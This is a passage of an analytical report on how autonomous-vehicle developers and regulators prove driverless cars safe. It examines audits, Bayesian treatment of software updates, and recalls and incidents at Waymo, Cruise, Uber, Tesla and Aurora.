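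TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has examined both companies. Aurora commissioned a review of its safety management system in 2024, and Waymo (2025) announced an audit of its safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies, interviewed staff and concluded that the programme followed industry guidance and an international standard for assurance cases. They also spent several days observing Waymo's remote assistance.

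Judging by Waymo's description, the audit examined how the company builds and manages its safety case. The auditors did not produce their own estimate of the cars' crash risk. A company can follow good procedures and still release software with a serious fault. For instance, Waymo's criteria cover traffic law, yet one of its cars illegally passed a school bus.

An assessor could go further and judge the evidence itself. Torc, another developer of driverless trucks, says a third party reviews its argument and the quality of the evidence for each claim. Torc also accepts that industry self-assessment isn't enough. Such a review is worth much more than an audit of procedures, as long as the assessor can report a bad result without losing the contract.

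Assessors can also write a counter-case, which argues that the car is *not* safe. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which outside experts looked for reasons to doubt their templates. A regulator could require the same kind of review for a real car and give the critics access to the test data. In the pedestrian example, a critic would probably learn more by asking for the 60 trials to be repeated with a volunteer's dark coat on the dummy than by checking that every form was signed.

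Even a fair assessor would find it hard to put a number on their confidence in the safety case. If the top claim needs all five sub-claims in the pedestrian branch, and the assessor is 95 per cent confident in each, overall confidence could be as low as 75 per cent. With 100 claims at 99 per cent each, it would be about 37 per cent if the doubts were independent, and could in theory fall to zero. These figures may be too pessimistic, because a strong part of the system can make up for a weak one, but allowing for that requires knowing how often the two fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues say that calculating confidence is a research topic, and that assessors will often have to judge whether the remaining doubts matter.

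Outsiders mostly can't make that judgement because they rarely see a full safety case. Companies have some good reasons to withhold parts of it from the public, such as protecting their designs and not helping attackers, but these don't justify keeping it from a regulator.

The best check on a safety case may be to compare its predictions with what happens after launch. Waymo says it does this with its crash data. Suppose a company predicts 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and its cars then have 25 in 20 million miles instead of the expected 10. If the prediction had been right, the chance of 25 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000. The cars' rate of 1.25 per million miles might still be well below human drivers' rate, but the regulator would have good reason to distrust the company's other predictions, including those about deaths, which take far longer to check.

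Waymo's public crash record shows that its cars have few crashes, but outsiders can't check whether Waymo predicted this in its safety case because the predictions behind its approvals aren't public. A company could make that check possible by giving its predictions to the regulator before launch, to be published a year later.

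## Keeping the evidence valid when software and roads change

A safety case approved in March covers the software and streets in use at that time. By autumn, the company may have retrained its perception network, entered another city and started driving on freeways. Each change can alter the true crash rate. Most releases differ only slightly from the one before, so the miles already driven are still useful evidence. But counting them in full would assume that the change did no harm, when the regulator is trying to find out whether it did.

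### What an old record is worth after an update

Zhao and colleagues extend their conservative Bayesian method to a system that has changed. The assessor still gives a confidence, θ, that the old version met its design goal, and adds a second, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old. For a move to another city, φ is the confidence that the car will be at least as safe in the new city as in the old one.

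The method again uses the least favourable prior that fits, which has three possibilities. With probability 1 − φ, the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. With probability 1 − θ, both are slightly too dangerous. Otherwise, both meet the goal. A long record without a death makes it unlikely that both versions are dangerous, but it doesn't help rule out a bad update to an almost perfect car, because the old version would have had the same clean record.

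In the earlier example, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needed 69 million miles without a death to accept the old version. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 per cent confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent around 170 million. The last figure is far higher than the old version's because the assessor had strong grounds for thinking that the old version met an ambitious goal, but has only a weaker comparison to go on for the new one.

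Driving the old version for longer helps only up to a point. Under the same assumptions, an assessor who is 80 per cent sure about the update would want roughly 160 million new miles, no matter how long the old record was. The old record can be enough by itself only if the assessor is at least 96 per cent sure. A company with a long record would therefore gain more from showing exactly what an update changed than from driving another hundred million miles on the old software.

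### Partial credit for miles driven elsewhere

Insurers have a similar problem when they set a price for a robotaxi service in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from a standard insurance method that blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, where Z = miles / (miles + K)

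K is the mileage at which a city's own record counts for half of the estimate. It is larger when crash rates fluctuate a lot within each city and smaller when the underlying rates differ a lot between cities. Jang applied the method to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, and the resulting weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. The rates in the table are crashes per million miles.

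| City | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight on own rate (Z) | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The average rate is 5.6, so the estimate for Phoenix is 0.46 × 2.9 + 0.54 × 5.6, or about 4.4. The same method pulls Austin's rate most of the way back to the average, even though the city had 74 crashes where the average rate would give about 41, a gap too large to put down to chance. An insurer can accept this error if its errors cancel out across cities, but officials in Austin should pay more attention to the 74 crashes.

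For a city with no record, Jang gives more weight to the cities it most resembles in street layout, population and past crashes. Boston's closest match is San Francisco. The model predicts 1.2 crashes per million miles in Boston, with a 95 per cent range from 0.14 to 8.3. A first million miles without a crash would lower the prediction to 0.55, and three crashes over that distance would raise it to 2.2.

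The updating is sensible, but Boston's starting figure of 1.2 looks too low, since even Phoenix has a rate of 2.9. The model multiplies the rate by about six for the software version that most of the fleet was running, and the prediction probably leaves this out. Including it would raise Boston's figure to about 7, close to San Francisco's.

Jang also tested the approach by withholding each city's data in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Models that allowed for differences between cities did far better than a single average. Weighting cities by their similarity did not clearly improve the predictions further, and Jang's simulations suggest that detecting an improvement would take about twelve cities. These results give decent support for counting miles from earlier cities as partial evidence about a new one, but not yet for assuming that Boston's results will resemble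 San Francisco's.

The crash reports distinguish only three software versions over those eleven months, too few to isolate a single release like the one that caused Waymo's failures around school buses.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these two requirements first conflicted in the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and send it past the extended stop arm.

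The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the investigation. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and issued a formal recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the fault and no collisions.

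Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin's school district had told NHTSA of five more school bus incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, though Waymo believed they now did better than human drivers around school buses.

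At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the case of the mistaken remote worker, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and prompted the worker, who was in Michigan, to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers. Correcting the August fault would not have prevented this. Incidents that look the same to a school can need different fixes, and each fix needs its own evidence that it works.

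In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

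Both statements can be true if the later incidents mostly happened before the end of March. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. The number of stopped school buses the cars met is also missing. If the regulator wants to know that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 5,000 stopped buses, the rule of 3 requires about 15,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each meet one stopped school bus a month would need five months of term time.

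In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had already required Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's public reply about citations doesn't include this figure.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began driverless service on California's freeways in November 2025. Its excellent injury record came from ordinary streets, so it was little help in judging whether the cars were ready for freeways.

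In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

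Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The fix seemed to work for four months. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, which affected five of its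 13 operating areas. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. This second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal and the officer was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

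California will lift its ban when Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. In its public statement, the department doesn't specify how many construction zones the cars would have to pass safely, or who would observe them. The cars had already gone four months without an incident between the June fix and the November incidents, so another few months without one would be weak evidence unless somebody counted the closures the cars encountered.

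These accounts cover at least 16 cars that entered construction zones, 15 of them on three days. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same layout of cones, but the rule of 3 assumes independent trials. If 500 cars pass one well-marked closure without trouble, Waymo learns mostly about that closure. To show that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 100, it would need about 300 *different* closures without a failure.

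### Floods and a power cut

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and systems dating back to March 2022, so the fault probably didn't come from a recent update and may have existed for years before a flood revealed it.

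Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. Limiting the operating domain this way is much easier to check than a software fix, because the company mainly has to show that its cars stayed away. The limit works less well for floods that nobody can forecast, such as one from a burst water main.

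In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city and exposed a problem that appears only when many self-driving cars need help at once. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. During the power cut, so many cars asked that answers came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

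If 700 cars ask Waymo's 70 or so remote staff for help at the same moment and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits five minutes. A company could test one car at a time at thousands of dark junctions and never find this delay. To find it, the company would have to simulate the whole fleet and its staff together.

### Why the injury rate did not reveal these failures

Waymo's injury rate remained far below the human benchmark during most of this. The school-bus fault lasted about eight weeks, from the first known case to the end of the update. Jang's mileage estimates suggest that Waymo drove roughly 20 million miles in that time. At its usual rate it would have had about 13 injury crashes, and chance alone could easily have made that 7 or 20. If the cars had illegally passed 100 school buses and one of those passes had injured a child, the total would have risen by one, which nobody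 could have distinguished from chance.

Most of the failures never entered the crash record, because the cars hit nobody. One recorded crash happened in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. These cases are no reason to doubt the low injury rate, but they show that a regulator who looks only at injuries will learn of some dangerous behaviour from school cameras and social media videos.

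A fix is also hard to confirm because freeway closures are rare. If a car meets one every 20,000 miles, a fleet has to drive 60 million freeway miles to meet 3,000. Simulation and track tests can provide many more encounters, but the old software had presumably passed Waymo's tests too. The tests would therefore have to include closure layouts that the engineers didn't have in mind when they wrote the fix.

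### What continued proof would require

Regulators would first need failure rates per encounter, such as illegal passes per thousand stopped school buses or incursions per thousand lane closures. NHTSA's request to Waymo comes close to this for one behaviour, since the agency also asked for the software version in each incident and how Waymo monitors compliance with school bus laws. But the agency made the request only after an investigation had begun. Companies could routinely report such figures for a short list of situations that regulators choose in advance.

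The cars' logs are not enough to calculate these rates. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone may not record that it encountered one, so its log will leave out some of the worst failures. Outside records can supply the missing cases. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and highway departments know which lanes they have closed and when.

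Before each release, engineers can run *regression tests*, which repeat situations that earlier software handled to check that the new version still handles them. The August 2025 release is a good reason to make these tests broad. It changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, but it made the car worse at waiting for a school bus. Tests limited to the parts the engineers meant to change could easily have missed this. Every failure on the road should lead to several new tests that vary the details, so that the software can't pass by handling only one particular bus on one particular street.

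A *staged release* puts the new software in a few cars first. Waymo released the school-bus fix this way over twelve days. How many faults a small first stage can catch depends on how often its cars meet the situation. If 150 cars each meet one stopped school bus a month, a month's trial would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one encounter in 50, but only about a 25 per cent chance if the fault occurs in one in 500. In July, the cars would meet hardly any school buses. The company could catch more faults by sending the first cars past schools, with safety drivers on board.

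The company and regulator should also agree on a *stopping rule* before the release, when there is no incident to defend. Suppose they will tolerate one illegal pass in 5,000 encounters, and agree to withdraw the software if two occur in the first 1,000. The rule would be triggered less than 2 per cent of the time by software that just met the standard, and about 96 per cent of the time by software that failed once in 200 encounters. Withdrawal need not mean grounding the fleet. For the school-bus fault, it might have been enough to keep cars away from schools at the start and end of the day, as Austin's district asked.

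Waymo quickly stopped freeway driving in both April and May 2026, but deciding when to restart was harder. Its recall report describes restrictions that lasted until the company had put its April measures in place and, after May, until it had found and addressed the causes. Both conditions concern the repair. A restart rule based on evidence would also require the cars to handle a set number of varied road closures with safety drivers on board before returning to freeways without them.

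Finally, outsiders need the mileage reports that Teoh and colleagues recommend. They also warn that reading crash reports by hand, as they did, cannot keep up with growing fleets. If companies also gave the software release for every mile and every crash, anyone could check whether a new version had a higher crash rate than the last. That would still leave out the school buses and most of the construction zones, because the Standing General Order covers only crashes. NHTSA would have to require companies to report serious traffic violations that hurt nobody, and how many times the cars faced the same situation and handled it correctly.

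## Which obstacle has stopped real deployments

California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 because they drove into closed lanes, and it wants evidence of a working fix before it lets them back. The ban involves both capability and proof, as most halts do, though some halts have little to do with either.

### How to diagnose a halt

For any halt, delay or restriction, we can ask what was missing, what would have lifted it, and what did lift it.

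One way to identify the obstacle that stopped a deployment is to ask what the decision-maker would do if they knew the car's true crash rate, or the true rate of whatever failure caused the halt. If they would still say no because that rate is too high, the obstacle is capability. If they would change their answer to yes, the obstacle is proof. If the rate would make no difference, because a law forbids the car or the money has run out, the obstacle is something else.

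What ended the restriction provides a check on this reasoning. New software suggests that the obstacle was capability, while a longer record with the same software suggests that it was proof. Companies often release new software and new test results together, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. Their explanations also call for some caution, since citing safety sounds better than admitting they can't get a permit.

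The decision-maker is not always a regulator. Companies often hold back their own vehicles, and a supplier can do it too.

Waymo's freeway ban started as a capability problem because its cars entered closed lanes, and even perfect evidence would only have confirmed that. It will become a proof problem if Waymo has a working fix but can't prove it works.

### Uber's fatal test crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to catch the car's mistakes. According to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024), the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and could not predict her path. The car's automatic braking was off, and the employee was allegedly watching a television show on her phone.

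The National Transportation Safety Board's final report found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 43 miles per hour, the car was then over 100 metres away from her. A car that responded in half a second and braked at 6 m/s² would have needed about 40 metres to stop. But Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, and each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of how she had been moving. The board gave the employee's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight.

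Uber stopped its road tests everywhere, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at lower speeds and with two employees in each car. In 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving programme to Aurora.

Uber's obstacle was technical capability. Knowing the car's true crash rate would have given Arizona a better reason to refuse Uber permission. An easier operating domain and closer supervision let Uber restart by reducing the demands on the software.

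Requiring proof of safety might still have saved Herzberg's life. Arizona had not made Uber show that its cars could respond safely to any particular kind of road user. A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road mid-block would probably have exposed the fault in an afternoon.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo run commercial driverless taxis in San Francisco, over the objections of city officials. It did so even though one commissioner, quoted by Brookings, said "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers.

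On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met state officials the next day. Three weeks later, the Department of Motor Vehicles wrote in its suspension order that the video Cruise had shown ended when the car first stopped, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise denied showing only part of the video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to show regulators the whole recording but had connection problems, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in November 2024 it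 admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

Cruise faced several obstacles in turn. The car failed to detect a person underneath it, which is a failure of capability. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars that November and changed the software to keep them stopped after such a crash. If that fault had been the only obstacle, the recall should have done much to restore the permit, but Cruise never resumed driverless service in California.

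The larger problem was that regulators could no longer trust Cruise's evidence. A company can demonstrate an upper bound on its crash rate only if it reports its crashes honestly, so one concealed injury casts doubt on its whole driving record. More driving would not have restored that trust, but an outside body with direct access to the cars' logs might have.

The programme ended because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and cost of building the business and growing competition. Cruise had by then resumed supervised driving in other cities. It is hard to say whether its cars would have proved good enough if the funding had continued, although their early crash rate in San Francisco was about four times Waymo's.

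### Tesla's move from supervised driving to robotaxis

Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reports that Tesla opened its service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that the robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. That comparison is too harsh on the robotaxis, because several of their crashes were bumps at 1 to 4 miles per hour, which human drivers seldom report.

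Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in Austin in January 2026. Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported that by June the company was offering unsupervised rides across the metropolitan area. City officials counted about 50 Tesla robotaxis and more than 250 Waymos there.

In July, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Live in the Future (2026) calculated that a human driver would have about a 35 per cent chance of the same result, assuming about 2.8 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Tesla would have needed nearly three times as many incident-free miles to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that its cars crash less often than human drivers.

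Tesla has since passed that distance, though the published totals differ. Mundo Now's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) gives nearly 2 million unsupervised miles when Tesla reported its third-quarter results. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) gives 3.11 million by mid-October, with no injuries. By the rule of 3, the demonstrated bound is 1.5 injury crashes per million miles for the lower total and 0.96 for the higher one. The IIHS study put the human rate in Austin at 1.42, so the bound is below the human rate only for the higher total. Even that total would not show that Tesla is as safe as a human driver, because Tesla drives mostly on slow streets, where a human driver would also have fewer injury crashes.

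Tesla's robotaxi fleet is hard to measure from registrations, because a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reported 1,302 Teslas and 1,297 Waymos on the Texas register on 10 November. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* put Tesla's fleet at 24 cars in Fort Worth and 5 in Miami.

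Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, says in Teslarati's *Tesla has a Cybercab problem nobody saw coming* (2026) that the factory builds the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, faster than the company can deploy it, so a shortage of vehicles has not held back deployment.

The remaining limits have different causes, so each needs its own diagnosis.

| Limit on Tesla | Position in late 2026 | What was missing | Obstacle |
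|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Driverless cars keep to slower streets in parts of each city | Safe enough driving, by Tesla's account | Capability |
| Hours | Night limit lifted in November | Reliable detection of small animals in the dark | Capability |
| California | A human driver in every car | A driverless permit and the evidence for one | Proof |
| Customers' own cars | Promised for the second quarter of 2027, in robotaxi areas only | New software, and newer computers in older cars | Capability |
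| Cybercab | Carrying passengers in Austin since September | A settled answer on whether it meets federal equipment rules | Law |

The first row comes from Tesla executives. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's AI work, told analysts in October that the main obstacles were still technological but might become mostly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). ClubAlfa's *Tesla, la guida (davvero) autonoma slitta al 2027* (2026) reports that he named safety as the bottleneck and the reason for staying on slower roads. None of the 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's file happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide, so the file contains no evidence about how the driverless cars would perform at highway speeds.

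Tesla set its own limit on night service and needed no regulator's approval to lift it. When it extended its Austin hours from 10 to 11 p.m., Elon Musk told people who asked for more that Tesla was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", the Los Angeles Times reported. On 12 November Tesla announced round-the-clock service in every city it served, eight in all according to Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026). The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports that a software upgrade came first. This sequence is consistent with a capability problem, but Tesla has published no night-time results and has not disclosed whether employees ride along after dark.

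California treats Tesla's service like a chauffeured car company because each car has a human safety driver, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give its data to the state. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts Tesla's logged test driving in California at 562 miles since 2016, compared with more than 13 million for Waymo before its commercial permit.

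Tesla runs driverless cars in Texas but not in California. The slow streets of San Jose are probably not much harder to drive than those of Austin, but the two states require different evidence. The obstacle in California is therefore proof, though the case is unusual because Tesla has chosen not to collect and submit the evidence that its rival did.

Tesla does not yet have an unsupervised product for privately owned cars, so regulators have had nothing to approve. Musk said in July 2025 that some owners would have unsupervised driving by the end of that year. Elluswamy now expects it around the second quarter of 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. Tesla has also conceded that cars with its older computer cannot run the unsupervised version.

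### Aurora's trucks

Aurora planned to launch driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2024, but postponed the launch to April 2025 to finish validating its system. Texas law didn't require this validation, so Aurora was following its own standard. Of the cases here, this is the closest to a delay caused by the need to prove safety. But validation also reveals faults, and outsiders can't tell how much of the extra time Aurora spent fixing them.

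Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked it to because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora said the observer was not needed for safety and would not drive. Aurora lacked its supplier's consent to leave the seat empty, which better driving or a longer record might not have secured.

Another obstacle was a rule written for human drivers. When a truck breaks down on a highway, the driver must set out warning triangles, which a driverless truck cannot do. In December 2024, the federal truck-safety agency refused Aurora's request to use flashing lights instead, but it granted a temporary waiver the following year.

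Aurora extended its driverless operation to nighttime in the summer of 2025 and passed 100,000 driverless miles that October. By the rule of three, even 100,000 miles without a crash would be compatible with a true rate as high as 30 crashes per million miles. Aurora's driving record could not have justified the launch or the extension to night driving, and the company relied on its safety case for both.

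### Robotaxis in China

*Hit the Road, Mac* (Farrah, 2026), testimony by the industry's chief lobbyist in Washington, put Baidu's fleet at about 1,700 vehicles in February 2026. Its rival Pony.ai was providing over 26,000 trips a week. More than 50 Chinese cities were testing self-driving vehicles, and by August 2024 the authorities had issued 16,000 test licences and opened 32,000 kilometres of road. The fleets have probably grown since February 2026. The testimony gives no crash rates for them.

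These fleets can drive only where city governments permit them, and it is difficult to tell what officials want to see before they agree. They may enlarge a zone because they have seen the cars do well in the old one, which would be a response to proof of safety, or because they want to attract the industry. Both motives are plausible because the national government treats self-driving cars as a strategic sector.

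Revenue also limits deployment, so a city could fully accept the safety evidence and still have few robotaxis. Farrah cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a Chinese robotaxi brings in up to $9,000 a year. At that rate, even a $30,000 car would take more than three years to earn back its purchase price, not counting electricity, repairs or remote staff.

Chinese companies also face a national security barrier abroad. A US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans automated driving software from companies linked to China, starting with model year 2027, regardless of how well the cars drive.

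### The case for proof

Several writers have argued for years that proving safety is the hard part. In 2016 Koopman and Michael Wagner listed reasons why ordinary vehicle testing would not work for self-driving cars. Nobody is on board to handle a failure, the requirements are too complex to write down, and engineers have no design to check the tests against when a component is learned. They recommended deploying in stages, starting with easy conditions. A year later, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues complained that the industry was racing to be first while ignoring both the verification of safety and the cost of building cars by the million. They warned that neglecting either could lead to a "winter of autonomous driving".

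In Scientific American, Shladover called ensuring safety the "dominant technological challenge" for deployment, but he put the difficulty of driving itself first among the lessons of the industry's missed forecasts. He also thought that Tesla's reliance on cameras alone appeared to rule out safe performance across real traffic and weather. Tesla now runs driverless cars with only cameras on slow streets, but fog, glare and high speeds are still a serious test of his claim.

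A more recent advocate is Stefan Heck, head of Nauto, which sells AI safety systems to truck fleets. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *The Biggest Gap in Driverless Trucking Isn’t Tech. It’s Safety Validation* (2026), he calls for hundreds of billions of miles of data and 99.99999 per cent reliability.

That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which failures it counts. One failure in 10 million miles would be excellent if the failures were injuries, but about seven times the rate for American drivers if they were deaths. The 200 billion miles is also excessive, because about 2 billion would be enough to show that a car with half the human death rate is safer. Heck expects up to 200,000 self-driving vehicles within two years. If each drove 40,000 miles a year, 200,000 vehicles would need 25 years to cover 200 billion miles.

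Heck's examples also weaken the claim in his headline. He describes a Waymo that drove into floodwater and a Cruise car that pulled over with a woman underneath it. Both vehicles did the wrong thing, and better measurement would have revealed faults that engineers would still have had to fix.

The strongest argument that proof of safety is the main obstacle is that companies and regulators are keeping cars that are already safe enough off the road. This must be true in some places, because Waymo's injury record is far better than that of human drivers in five urban areas, and its cars have never driven on many similar streets elsewhere. Tesla's supervised cars in California and Aurora's months of validation may be other examples.

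But it is easy to overestimate how many cars proof of safety would release. Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026) reports that Waymo has just over 4,000 vehicles in 15 American markets, with 15 more markets planned. Waymo's fleet would be no larger the day after every regulator accepted its safety record. Confirming that a particular car was held back unnecessarily would also require releasing it with the same software and seeing it perform well, and companies rarely leave their software unchanged for that long.

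### The case for capability

The most persuasive advocates of this view now run fleets. Tesla has a strong incentive to blame regulators for its small service areas, and it has often promised more than it delivered, so Elluswamy's admission that the technology is still the main obstacle is stronger evidence than the same claim from a critic. His forecast that the main obstacle will be regulatory by mid-2027 deserves much less weight because Tesla has missed earlier target dates.

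Missy Cummings, a safety engineer at George Mason University, makes the broader claim that computer vision systems struggle with basic operations "when the world does not match their training data". The 2024 Brookings article that quotes her also expresses doubt that computers will ever beat human drivers in all conditions. It concluded that the safety advantage was unproven, but Waymo's record on ordinary streets has since made that conclusion out of date. Waymo's trouble with floods, school buses and road works fits Cummings's description well. After cars got stuck on flooded roads in San Antonio, Waymo kept its service there closed for five months, according to UA.News.

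The best argument that limited technical capability is the main obstacle comes from comparing states. If legal requirements to prove safety were the main obstacle, driverless cars should have become widespread in states without them. Texas has no such requirement, but Waymo and Tesla together had only about 2,600 cars registered there in November 2026, in a state with over 20 million vehicles. California requires much more, yet Waymo built a large service there.

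This shows that legal demands for proof do not explain most of the shortage. The need for proof can still delay deployment, because companies also demand it of themselves. A company that launches in Texas on weak evidence risks a fatal crash, a lawsuit and a shutdown like Cruise's, so its own safety board may block a launch that the state would allow. Aurora's delay is an example. Only the companies' internal records could show how often their boards wait for more evidence about a car that was already good enough.

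### The case for cost, law or public trust

Farrah told the Senate that the absence of a federal framework leaves American companies fighting "with one hand tied behind their backs". The complaint is partly justified for vehicles like the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, because federal equipment rules assume both. Clubic reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry within hours of the Cybercab's first paid rides to find out how Tesla had certified it. Unlike Zoox, Tesla had not applied for an exemption. Federal law is hardly an obstacle for ordinary cars with added sensors, and even without the framework, the pace of American deployment is rising steadily, according to Farrah's own testimony.

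In surveys, public distrust looks like a serious barrier. A February 2026 Pew poll, described in Boston 25 News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*, found that seven in ten American adults were not comfortable riding in a driverless car and only 7 per cent were very or extremely comfortable.

But 7 per cent of American adults is about 19 million people. If each of them took one ride a month, they would take over 4 million rides a week, more than eight times the 500,000 paid rides Waymo provides. Not all of them live where the cars operate, but a service of today's size probably does not need most of the public as customers. Waymo's cars average about 18 paid rides a day each, so they are not idle for lack of willing passengers.

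Farrah argues that experience builds trust, citing a J.D. Power study in which 77 per cent of people who had ridden in a self-driving car were comfortable with testing on streets and highways, compared with 35 per cent of other residents of the same cities. Some of that gap must come from nervous people choosing not to ride.

People who never ride in robotaxis can still stop them through politics. The Los Angeles Times reports that San Diego's council has asked California for control over when and how robotaxis operate in the city, and that Culver City has voted to regulate where companies charge, store and clean them. Santa Monica residents have obstructed Waymo's cars because of its noisy charging depots. Proof of a low crash rate would not address complaints about noise at night, but it might do more in San Diego, where a councillor objected to hazards on the streets.

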